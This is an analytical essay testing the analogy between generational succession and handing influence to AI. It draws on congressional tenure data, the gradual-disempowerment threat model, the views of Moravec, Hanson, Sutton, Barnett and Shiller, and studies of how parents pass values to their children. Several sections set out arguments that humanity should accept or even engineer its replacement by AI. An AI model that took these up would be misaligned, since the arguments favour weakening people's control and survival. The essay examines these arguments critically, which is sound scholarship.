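# Generational succession as an analogy for ceding influence to AI

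## What passes from one generation to the next, and what might pass to AI

Generational succession is the passing of property, office, votes and cultural influence from older people to younger ones. It happens constantly in every society, and most people accept it, even though the young regularly use what they receive in ways the old dislike. Some writers hold that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are successors of the same kind, since people make and shape them but do not fully control what they later do. On that view, people should also accept AI succession, in which most influence over the future passes from people to AI systems, whether or not people survive. The central thesis, called the parity claim, is that losing influence to AI is morally no worse than losing it to later human generations.

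### How influence changes hands between generations

Property passes by gift and sale during life and by inheritance at death. Offices change hands through elections, promotions, retirements and dismissals. Votes are not strictly passed on, because people gain a vote on reaching voting age and keep it until death. The electorate changes as new voters join and older ones die. People can pass on culture without losing it, as when a grandmother teaches a song she still knows, but older people lose their share in deciding which songs come next.

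All of this takes decades, and the two generations live through most of them together. If a woman has a daughter at 30 and dies at 80, their lives overlap for 50 years. If the voting age is 18, the daughter gets her vote when her mother is 48, and they can vote in the same elections for 32 years. In that time the mother can argue, vote the other way, change her will, and see much of what her daughter's generation does with its power.

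The membership of the United States House of Representatives changes gradually, even though voters fill all 435 seats every two years and could in principle replace the whole chamber in a day. The Clerk of the House's *Terms of Service for Members of the House of Representatives* (2026) lists the date on which each member's present service began. By a count from that list, on May 1, 2026, 145 members (a third of the House) had served without a break for at least ten years, 50 for at least twenty, and 19 for at least thirty. Two more, Kweisi Mfume and Cleo Fields, had sat in the Congress of 1995–96, left, and returned decades later. Thirty years thus replaced about 96% of the membership, but each new group joined many experienced members. When the current Congress convened in January 2025, the average representative already had 8.6 years of service in the chamber, and about 23% had more than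 twelve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Careers* (2025). In the Senate, where only a third of the seats come up at each election, the average was 11.2 years, and 45% of members had more than twelve.

New House members are not always young, so generations turn over more slowly than seats do. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that Generation X, born from 1965 to 1980, first outnumbered Baby Boomers in the House in January 2025, when its oldest members were about to turn 60.

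Rules and incentives decide how fast one generation gives way to the next, within a limit set by death. In the nineteenth century, the average US representative had served 2.5 years when a new Congress began, compared with 9.3 years so far in the twenty-first. Before the 1860s, 40% or more of members commonly chose not to run again; since 1900 the average has been about 11.6%. Nineteenth-century members left partly because Washington was unpleasant and a seat brought little power. Later members stayed because seniority and committee posts made staying worthwhile. Legislatures are a favourable case for succession because members must regularly face election, whereas nothing comparable forces the owner of a family firm to step aside.

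### How influence could pass to AI without a seizure of power

Most of today's leading AI systems are built around large language models. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. They then adjust its behaviour using feedback on its answers and, at some companies, a written set of principles. Researchers use the term "alignment" for how well the resulting dispositions fit what the system's makers or users intend or value.

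In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could take over slowly, without a plot or the power grab usual in takeover stories. They begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve human wants as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people deliberately control these institutions by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They think the larger part is that none of these institutions has ever been able to run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

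In the United States, about 60% of economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages, so firms make what people want. If AI systems did most work better and more cheaply, wages would shrink, and so would the consumer spending that guides production. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would fall behind rivals that did not, so managers would face pressure to hand more decisions to AI, whatever their own preferences.

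Governments depend on people too, for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, where rulers have less reason to listen to citizens because the money does not come from citizens' work. Tax revenue from AI companies could have the same effect. Automated police and armies would also remove a longstanding check on power, soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Culture has also depended on people. Beliefs could spread only through human believers, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such a creed going even if it harmed its followers.

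Fixing one problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. The paper compares this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and have wider reach than before, yet remain marginal within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure basic needs because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and materials.

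*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that human workers will first compete with teams of people and AI, rather than with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, even though their work fits human values less well, influence starts to shift away from people while they still hold every job title.

Generational succession changes which people an institution depends on, whereas the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would end its dependence on people. House members who have arrived since 1996 still answer to human voters, and a new cohort of taxpayers has replaced the one the treasury lost.

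*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of the proposed mechanism of gradual disempowerment but disputes the outcome. It argues that if human labour loses its value, income goes to the owners of capital, who by default are people, so influence would concentrate in a few human hands. It also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves be pushed aside if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. It guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is roughly a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from badly aligned AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different concern, that the gradual scenarios assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose their place.

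The objection about ownership counts against the claim that every human being loses influence, but it is much less reassuring for the large majority who own little capital. The same essay also makes the best case it can for the view it doubts, in which competition among some twenty AI companies rewards people for giving their systems more and more latitude. People in that scenario adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, including the belief that AI succession is fine. If that is right, wide acceptance of the parity claim could help bring about the AI succession it excuses.

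### Losing influence, being harmed and dying out

Writers on the subject often conflate three questions: whether influence will pass to AI, whether people would be worse off if it did, and whether any people would be left. Evidence about one is rarely evidence about the others.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales distinguishes three meanings of disempowerment. Domination is AI systems holding illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is people losing the ability to feed and house themselves, form relationships and build good lives. Disenfranchisement is humanity losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and AI succession is closest to this. Bales mostly leaves open whether any of these would be bad, because a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it.

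Influence also differs in who holds it and what it covers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One group can therefore have control while another lacks it, and a person can lose it at one level and keep it at another. Someone with no say in national policy may still run her own household. On this definition, people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts the arrangements they rely on to get what they want.

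Losing influence could in some cases leave people better off. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that well-aligned AI might decide many things more competently and less selfishly than people do, and that refusing to hand those decisions over could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues see a loss even in the prosperous version of their scenario, because humanity could no longer choose how resources are used. The disagreement is about how much influence matters when the results are good, so forecasts of living standards can't settle it.

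Extinction requires yet another argument. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and note that people could permanently lose all meaningful influence while surviving in comfort. They add that delegating decisions does not amount to permanent disempowerment as long as people can realistically take them back. The outcomes are still connected because, as Bales points out, many decisions today are made by people who care whether humanity continues, and handing those decisions to systems that do not care would remove a safeguard.

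An outgoing human generation loses influence, may live quite well on its pensions and savings, and then dies, while humanity continues. The parity claim is strongest if AI succession would follow the same pattern. Defending an AI succession that ends in human extinction requires a different argument, because no handover between generations has ever ended that way.

### What an argument by analogy has to show

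The parity claim relies on an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the usual form of such arguments. A familiar case (the source) resembles a disputed case (the target) in known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. Here the source is generational succession, the target is AI succession, and the further feature is moral acceptability. The resemblances do not guarantee the conclusion, and how much they support it depends on which ones the argument uses.

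A long list of resemblances may be worth little. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think them inhabited. But a planet can have all these features and still be barren, because the list leaves out water, air and temperature. The description "people made it, shaped it and cannot control it" has the same weakness, since it fits children and perhaps AI systems, but also a campfire that has spread to the forest.

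Differences can also defeat an analogy, but only if they matter to the verdict. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The maker owed her reasonable care because she had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later applied the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. The many differences between ginger beer and lifts did not affect the duty. But the principle did not apply when a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. That one difference was enough because it removed the reason for the earlier verdict.

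Some features cannot yet be classed as similarities or differences between children and AI systems. Children are certainly moral patients, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake, but nobody knows whether AI systems are or will be.

People do not accept generational succession in every form. If a country's young adults stripped their parents of their savings and votes, power would pass from old to young, but most people would condemn it. So ordinary succession must be acceptable for some reason beyond the fact that one generation replaces another. Seven features might explain it: children inherit some of their parents' values, they continue something their parents belonged to, death forces parents to give way, each generation has only a limited right to bind the next, children have moral claims of their own, the people giving way have in some sense agreed to it, and parents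 usually love the people who replace them.

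## The argument and its main versions

Writers who accept AI succession do not all accept the same thing. Some claim only that it would be no worse than what happens to every human generation. Others hold that people may welcome it, and a few think that people should bring it about. The reasoning behind all three positions can run as follows:

1. People alive today will lose almost all their influence to later human generations, whom they shape but do not control.
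2. How bad that loss is depends only on certain features of the successors and of the way they take over.
3. AI succession would have those features to at least the same degree.
4. Therefore, losing influence to AI is morally no worse than losing it to later human generations.
5. Losing influence to later human generations is acceptable.
6. AI systems would gain their influence without anyone wronging the people who lose it.
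7. Therefore, people may accept AI successors.
8. AI successors would have much better lives than the human beings who would otherwise exist.
9. When people can greatly benefit future generations at little cost to themselves, they should.
10. Therefore, people should make way for AI.

Line 4, the parity claim, leaves open whether either loss is acceptable. Someone who dreads what her grandchildren will do with the world could agree with the claim and think both losses are bad. Most of the dispute is about which features belong in line 2 and whether AI systems have them.

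The parity claim also does not imply that bringing about AI succession is permissible, which is why the argument includes line 6. A man who dies in his sleep at 80 may lose as many remaining years as a man whose nephew smothers him at 80, but only the second death involves wrongdoing.

The last three lines do not depend on the first seven and could hold even if AI systems were nothing like children. The parity claim could also be true if nobody had any duty to make way.

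### Children of the mind

The comparison of AI systems with children is older than large language models. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave it its best-known form in the book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec argued that humans rely on both genes and a vast body of knowledge kept in brains, libraries and computers. That culture still needs living people, but once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, it could pass from one generation of machines to the next without any. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec described genes and culture as two forms of heredity and said that culture already contained far more information. He wrote that machines that learn human skills, share human goals and take their shape from human values "can be viewed as our children".

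This gives some support to line 3, because it identifies something that people could hand down to machines as well as to their children. It gives less support to the idea that the handover is acceptable. Moravec called the development "very natural", but natural things can be harmful. In *Mind Children* the human race ends up "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and "usurped" is an odd word for an inheritance because it implies that power was taken wrongfully. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for the New Yorker, found the book thought-provoking on every page but suggested that Moravec had neglected its darker psychological and moral implications.

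Moravec later described a gentler handover in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). Taxes on robot companies would pay for pensions, and the retirement age would fall gradually towards birth, giving "the original-model human race" a long and comfortable retirement. But the human parents would keep control of their machine children. Only humans would vote, and the law would be built into the machines' characters. Moravec expected few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because their makers could design them to enjoy it.

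In Moravec's account, people lose control mainly in outer space, where machines and former humans would redesign themselves without direction from human voters. Those who failed to keep up with their neighbours would probably be eaten, and others would use their matter and useful thoughts. Moravec thought this might be routine for humans who stayed too long on Earth before converting themselves. One of the earliest detailed accounts of "mind children" therefore combines pensions with servitude and predation, and lacks most of what makes ordinary succession acceptable.

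Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, borrowed Moravec's phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), answering the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children." But much of the essay is about people replacing their own worn-out organs, and eventually their brains, until they become machines themselves. Minsky therefore saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them". If people did become machines, some of the heirs would be the same people who had built the machines, and a woman who kept her friends, savings and vote through the change would not yet have handed anything to a successor.

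Moravec left the same ambiguity, writing that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or else transformed itself, depending on one's point of view. The difference matters because people who transform themselves don't need a comparison with children to justify what follows. Minsky wanted people to be able to live for centuries, which would delay the usual handover to the young. Some people in the audiences he polled said that the old must die so that the young can clear away their worn-out ideas. Minsky took this more seriously than the worry that a long life would be boring, but thought it a poor answer if human minds were already near their limits.

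### Descendants, rivals and a matter of choice

The economist Robin Hanson defends something close to the parity claim in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He thinks that fear of AI draws on an old instinct against strange and powerful outsiders, and that the instinct is mistaken here because AI systems are, in his view literally, our descendants. He imagines someone who wants to ban people from leaving Earth because space is much bigger, so people living there would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. Hanson replies that no space people exist yet, and until they do, nobody can be on Earth's side of a rivalry with them. He argues that the same is true of humans and AI.

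The appeal to kinship is a good reply to someone who wants a feud, but a weaker one to someone who is afraid of being killed. If there were strong evidence that the settlers would come back and bomb Earth, people on Earth would have reason to stop the launch, even if the settlers were their own grandchildren. Hanson also argues that there is no such evidence about AI, because AI systems in 2023 were far from being able or inclined to kill everyone. But that is a forecast about capabilities and motives, and kinship is not evidence for it.

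Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system through reward), treats kinship more loosely. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that people could regard AI systems as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide that "they're not us" and be horrified. "It's our choice," he said, though it puzzled him that people could choose how to see something they feel so strongly about. He considers succession by AI or by augmented humans inevitable and encourages people to view it positively. He ranks the arrival of designed intelligence with the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. This goes well beyond parity, since people don't regard a new generation of voters as a new stage of the universe.

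If kinship with AI is a choice, it can't give everyone a reason to accept losing influence to AI systems, which is what Hanson uses it to do. A person who declines to see them as her offspring has made no mistake, so the relationship gives her no such reason. The comparison with adoption does not solve this problem for Sutton. Adoptive parents create a real bond with real duties when they choose to treat a child as theirs, but they choose only for their own household, and their decision does not oblige their neighbours to leave property to the child.

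Patel argued that even if AI systems count as part of humanity, that is not enough to make people comfortable about handing them power. The Nazis were human, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about its taking over. The parity claim therefore has to specify which human generation it means. If it means only that AI would be no worse than the worst successors people could have, it is very weak. To reassure anyone, it has to compare AI with the human generations that people can reasonably expect.

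Patel suggested treating AI as sensible parents treat children. They don't plan for a son to become president, but they try to give him sound values in case he does. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but thought people could still teach honesty and a refusal to take part in harmful projects. Sutton accepted teaching general principles and added that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people".

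That condition is hard to reconcile with a harsher exchange in a Wall Street Journal article, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reposted. When asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". He could deny that human genes are sacred without approving of the killing, but an extermination would plainly break his own rule about voluntary change.

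Others put conditions on the successors. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, asks whether they would be conscious, be distinct individuals, and have art, philosophy and curiosity. He thinks modern AI is on track to produce separate individuals, since millions of copies of a model already run at once, but he is unsure whether many copies working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind. None of these conditions requires descent from humans. An alien civilisation could meet them all, and an unconscious machine trained entirely on human writing would fail the first. Anyone who accepts AI successors on these terms is relying on their qualities rather than on the comparison with children.

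### The aristocrats and the peasants

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, argues from history that a peaceful loss of human power need not be bad. The 18th-century aristocracy could have tried to stop the industrial revolution, and might have stayed dominant for a few more decades. But many individual aristocrats probably did well out of reform, and some became industrialists. In time they came to care more about other people's welfare than about their class's dominance.

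Barnett thinks people now face a similar choice. They could slow AI down to keep their share of wealth and power for longer. Or they could take the benefits as individuals, come to regard sophisticated AI agents as people, and perhaps join them by uploading their minds to computers. He concedes this view is extremely unpopular, and suspects the equivalent view was just as unpopular among aristocrats.

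One strength of the comparison is that it describes a group that lost power while many of its members gained, and hardly anyone today thinks the loss was a tragedy. It also explains why "humanity" may not defend its position even if most people want it to, since no single agent makes that decision.

But the main reason not to mourn the aristocracy's power is that peasants already existed. They worked the land, paid rents and dues, went hungry in bad years and had little say in the laws they lived under. Aristocrats who clung to their privileges were withholding something from people with a claim to it. Most of the AI systems that might one day take over do not exist yet, so nobody is withholding anything from them today. If people decide never to build them, that decision will exclude no one, just as a couple who stop at two children do not oppress a third. Hanson's point about space people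 applies here too, because a side that does not exist yet can be neither resented as a rival nor liberated from oppression.

Some AI systems already exist, and any that are moral patients may already be owed decent treatment. It does not follow that people should build billions more and let them run things.

The aristocracy comparison would become much stronger if people built many AI systems with interests of their own and then kept them in the servitude that Moravec imagined, because those systems would be in something like the peasants' position. This is a reason to think carefully before creating such beings, since refusing them power would be much easier to justify morally before they existed than afterwards.

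Aristocrats could also lose only so much power. When democracy replaced privilege, a duke's great-grandson still had one vote, like everyone else. But AI systems can be copied, so if each copy had an equal vote, the human share of the vote could shrink to almost nothing as more copies were made.

Individual gains also don't show that the group's loss is harmless. Each fishing crew does better by catching more cod, and the fishery can still collapse. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, has the same structure. Individual gains help explain why people might go along with AI succession, but people can also go along with something that harms them as a group, as the fishing crews did.

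### Shiller's case for making way

The philosopher Derek Shiller goes furthest, with *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He proposes that once people can design artificial creatures that have significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, people "should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give the resources to those creatures. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

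Shiller makes two assumptions without trying to prove them. The first is that people will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness, love and creativity. The second is that leaving out human failings will be comparatively easy. Evolution shaped human bodies to survive, whether or not people were happy, so people age, fall ill, want things they cannot have and treat one another cruelly. Artificial creatures need not inherit these problems.

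Shiller then turns to what people owe the future. A decision to burn more coal changes who meets whom, and so which people are born. If those people have lives worth living, they can't say that the decision made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think it is wrong to take a small benefit now if it places far greater burdens on whoever lives later, which he calls the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. His argument relies on its counterpart, the Future Beneficence Principle, under which people should greatly improve future lives when this takes comparatively little sacrifice, even if doing so changes who will exist.

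Shiller gives two reasons why anyone who accepts the first principle should accept the second. One is that a choice that decides who will exist selects between a better-off population and a worse-off one, rather than changing any particular person's well-being, so it becomes hard to distinguish harming the future from failing to benefit it. The other is that nearly every policy with long-term effects does some harm and some good, so if only the harms counted, people could hardly adopt any policy.

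The practical reason proves less than Shiller needs. Benefits must carry some weight to offset harms, but they need not carry as much weight as harms. Someone could give future benefits half the weight of future harms, approve a railway that does far more good than damage, and still think people have no strong reason to replace themselves. The point about who will exist is harder to answer, because a defender of humanity can't point to an identifiable victim whether or not humanity is replaced.

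Shiller gets from the Future Beneficence Principle to replacement by adding that resources are finite, and that the land and energy that keep human beings alive could support artificial lives that go much better. He compares this with Julian Savulescu's Procreative Beneficence, a principle in reproductive ethics under which parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. Shiller extends it to the choice between human and artificial progeny. His argument comes closest to the generational analogy here, but while the parity claim is a reason to accept AI successors because they would be like children, Shiller thinks people should prefer them because they would be better off than children.

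Shiller rules out both force and suicide. Humanity would end because people had fewer children or none, and the last of them would have their artificial progeny for company. He deliberately leaves open whether there is an obligation to bring this about, allows that people who keep having children may be doing nothing wrong, and says only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing". But anyone who reads the "should" in the Future Beneficence Principle as binding will conclude that there is a duty.

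Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfection makes life valuable. He replies that designers could build in whatever struggles turn out to be good for the creatures, and that humanity is unlikely to have hit on the ideal amount of misery by luck. The second is that it would be better to improve human beings. He expects starting afresh to be easier, and says human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. The third appeals to the value of diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than people do, and that a few small human communities could survive as a token.

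The argument has an unwelcome consequence when applied to groups of humans. Suppose people in one region have harder lives than people elsewhere, and their hardships are expensive to fix. The same reasoning seems to imply that they should let their community dwindle and leave its resources to happier strangers. Most people would think it better to help them, even at greater expense, and would not fault them for wanting grandchildren. If that reaction is right, something besides the well-being of future lives matters in deciding who should inherit the Earth.

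Shiller allows that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that artificial minds are possible or that anyone could recognise them, claim that human beings have something irreplaceable, or hold that people owe little to future generations. He finds doubts about artificial minds very reasonable, but warns that someone who relies on those doubts alone will have no answer to the argument if the science changes.

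### Who holds these views now

In September 2025, AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reported that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence US policy on AI. Faggella asked them to think of consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch now carrying it. He argued that if AI could carry the flame much further, people should consider letting it.

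The guests disagreed. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Some of the others were transhumanists, who want a version of humanity to continue with longer lives and enhanced minds. Some were posthumanists, who hope for descendants that are no longer human. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be okay if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

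The headline "people who actually want AI to replace humanity" fits only some of these people, because they differ in how they would feel if humans stayed in charge. Faggella would be disappointed, since he considers keeping the species as it is a silly aim. Google co-founder Larry Page probably would be too. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing at a party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The AI company researcher, as quoted by Vox, accepts human extinction but does not ask for it. Barnett denies that a peaceful loss of power is necessarily bad, but he could hold that view and still be content if it never happened.

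It is unclear how many people hold any of these views. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, thinks that the people who want humanity to get out of the way are few but in very influential positions. Vox calls the outlook highly influential, citing the guest list and the technology executives who have aligned themselves with effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But attending a symposium does not commit anyone to its theme, as Carson demonstrated, and an investor who puts the movement's abbreviation in his social media profile may mean only that he likes fast technical progress.

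*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why such ideas appeal to people close to AI development. People building a technology that might end badly feel a tension between their work and its danger, and the tension grows as powerful AI gets nearer. Ideas that relieve it tend to spread, especially if they make the builder a hero on the right side of history. The essay treats welcoming AI successors as one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. More often, people tell themselves that the good guys had better build powerful AI first, or that the risk is not so high.

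## How much of their values parents pass to their children

Value inheritance is the degree to which being made or raised by someone leads successors to share that person's values. It is probably the most obvious reason for accepting one's children as successors. Anyone who claims that AI systems would do no worse needs to know how well children inherit values. Researchers have studied this for decades, mostly by asking parents and children the same questions about politics and religion.

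Value inheritance is hard to measure because its definition depends on why the child holds a value. A father and daughter may both distrust banks because he taught her to, because they share genes that make them wary, or because the only bank in town once cheated everybody. A survey records the same agreement in all three cases.

### Comparing parents with their children

In the spring of 1965, researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed 1,669 final-year students at 97 American secondary schools and 1,992 of their parents. Jennings and Niemi (1966), in *Family Structure and the Transmission of Political Values*, paired each student with a parent and compared their answers. Earlier work had often relied on people's memories of what their parents thought, but here both generations answered for themselves. The sample did not include the students, about a quarter of that age group,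 who had already left school.

Jennings and Niemi summarised the agreement between parents and children on each subject as a correlation. A correlation of 1 means that the children rank in the same order as their parents, and 0 means that a parent's answer doesn't help predict the child's.

| Subject | Parent–student correlation |
|---|---|
| Party loyalty | 0.47 |
| Whether the federal government should integrate schools | 0.34 |
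| How literally to take the Bible | 0.30 |
| Whether schools may start the day with a prayer | 0.29 |
| Whether a legally elected Communist may take office | 0.13 |
| Cynicism about the national government | 0.12 |
| Whether someone may give a speech against religion | 0.05 |

Children picked up their parents' labels more reliably than the beliefs that usually go with them. The revised version of *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* (Jennings and Niemi, 1968) gives a coefficient of 0.88 for church membership but 0.34, on the same measure, for beliefs about the Bible. A child goes to the same church every week for years, usually with family, but few families discuss whether an elected Communist should take office, and many adults have no settled opinion about it. Even a devoted child could not reliably match an answer that the parent would have changed a month later,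 so low correlations partly reflect how loosely people hold some of their opinions.

Rebellion explains little of the disagreement. Only 38% of the students reported important disagreements with their parents, and fewer than 15% of those said these were political or social. Jennings and Niemi thought it much more likely that neither the students nor their parents had noticed most of the differences.

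Percentages can make inheritance look stronger than it is. In 59% of the pairs, parent and student were both Democrats, both Republicans or both Independents. But based on each generation's totals, about 35% of the pairs would have matched even if students had been paired with parents at random.

More recent figures are higher still, partly because they were counted differently. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children* (2023) draws on a 2019 survey of 1,811 parents, each paired with a child aged 13 to 17. Among Republican parents, 81% had a Republican teenager, and among Democratic parents, 89% had a Democratic one. In 1965 the figures were 51% and 66%. Pew grouped Independents who leaned towards a party with that party's supporters, and doing the same with the 1965 data raises those figures to about 65% and 78%, which closes about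 half of the gap. The rest may reflect a real change, or the younger age of Pew's teenagers.

The results for religion were similar. Among Protestant parents, 82% had a Protestant teenager. Among Catholic parents, 81% had a Catholic teenager, and among parents with no religion, 86% had a teenager with none. Wanting to pass on a religion did not seem to help much. In a separate survey, 70% of White evangelical parents thought it extremely or very important that their children share their religious beliefs, compared with 8% of parents with no religion. Yet evangelical parents were, if anything, slightly less likely than parents with no religion to have a teenager who matched them. This compares groups, so effort could still make a difference within each one.

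Teenagers also live in their parents' homes, and some of them change their minds after leaving. When Pew asked adults in 2015 about the religion of the people who raised them, 79% of those from wholly Protestant homes were still Protestant. Among those from Catholic homes, 62% were still Catholic, and 62% of those from homes without religion still had none. Children's religion was much harder to predict when their parents differed from each other. Of people with one Protestant and one Catholic parent, 38% were Protestant, 29% were Catholic and 26% had no religion.

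### Children who misread their parents

Jennings, Stoker and Bowers (2009) reaffirmed the view that parents pass their politics directly to their children. They found that the link held up under extensive statistical controls, and that what children acquire early affects their political development as adults. Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, quote this conclusion and argue that it gives parents too much credit. They imagine a Republican couple with two Republican children. The daughter knows her parents' party and wants to share it. The son wrongly believes they are Democrats and becomes a Republican to be different. A survey that only compares the parents' party with the children's would count both children as cases of successful transmission.

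Ojeda and Hatemi therefore used two American surveys, one of 8,636 families in 1988 and one of mothers and their children in 2006 and 2008, in which people gave their own party and the party they believed their parents had. In the 1988 survey, 46.5% of children knew their mother's party and shared it, and 23.3% knew it and rejected it. Another 18.5% were wrong about her party but adopted the one they thought she had, and 11.7% were wrong and rejected the one they thought she had. The results for fathers were almost identical. In the later survey, 48.8% knew and shared their mother's party, so by this strict measure parents passed on their party less than half the time in both surveys.

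Parents may still influence children who are wrong about their politics. About 61% of the children who were mistaken about their mother's party in 1988 adopted the party they thought she had, compared with about 67% of those who were right. Many children apparently try to adopt their parents' politics but misjudge what those politics are. Another possible explanation is that people who know little about their mother's politics assume she agrees with them. It's hard to tell these explanations apart with only one round of questions.

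The strict definition also leaves out much of what a parent might care about. A boy might inherit his mother's cautious temperament, grow up in the union town she chose, and end up voting as she does without ever learning how she votes. Ojeda and Hatemi would not count this as transmission, but he still inherited her values, since he holds them partly because of the genes and upbringing she gave him.

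It is less clear whether a good relationship helps. In the 1965 data, agreement hardly depended on how close parent and child were or how much control the parent had. The sexes of the parent and child also made almost no difference. *One way or another…or both*, a 2024 study of how families pass on inclusive attitudes, likewise found that sons and daughters resembled their parents equally, but it found that fathers' characteristics and relationships within the family could strengthen the resemblance.

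### Separating genes from upbringing

Researchers can't separate the effects of genes and upbringing by comparing parents with their biological children, because the parents supplied both. Every biological child also gets half their genes from each parent, so researchers can't compare families in which parent and child are more or less genetically similar.

Comparing identical and fraternal twins solves this problem. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra similarity between identical twins must come from their extra shared genes.

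The usual method divides the variation in a trait across a population into three parts. Call the part due to genetic differences *h*, the part due to surroundings that twins share *c*, and the part due to everything else *e*. The three add up to 1. Identical twins share all of *h* and all of *c*, while fraternal twins share half of *h* and all of *c*, so their correlations should be:

- identical twins: *h* + *c*
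- fraternal twins: *h*/2 + *c*

Subtracting the fraternal twins' correlation from the identical twins' correlation leaves *h*/2, so *h*, which geneticists call heritability, is twice that difference. The effect of shared surroundings, *c*, is twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one, and *e* is 1 minus the identical correlation.

Alford, Funk and Hibbing applied these formulas to thousands of American twin pairs in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005). For party affiliation, the correlation was 0.55 between identical twins and 0.48 between fraternal twins. Heritability is twice the difference, or 0.14. Shared surroundings account for 0.41 of the variation (twice 0.48, minus 0.55), and everything else accounts for the remaining 0.45.

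The twins had also said whether they agreed with, disagreed with or were uncertain about 28 short phrases, such as "death penalty" and "foreign aid". Alford and colleagues analysed each response separately and then combined all 28 into an index of conservatism.

| | Genes | Shared surroundings | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party affiliation | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Average of the 28 attitudes | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
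| Conservatism index | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Shared surroundings mattered more than genes for only four of the 28 attitudes: those toward abortion, gay rights, unmarried couples living together, and liberals. Party affiliation also depended more on upbringing, and Alford and colleagues compared it to religious denomination. The children of Methodists tend to be Methodists because their parents took them to a Methodist church, not because of their genes. How devout they are, or how they feel about the death penalty, may depend more on temperament.

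"Everything else" covers friends, jobs, illnesses and luck, but also hasty or ambiguous answers. Its share is 0.53 for the average attitude but 0.35 for the index, probably because quirks in individual answers tend to cancel out when researchers combine them. Some of what looks like independence from one's family is therefore noise in the survey.

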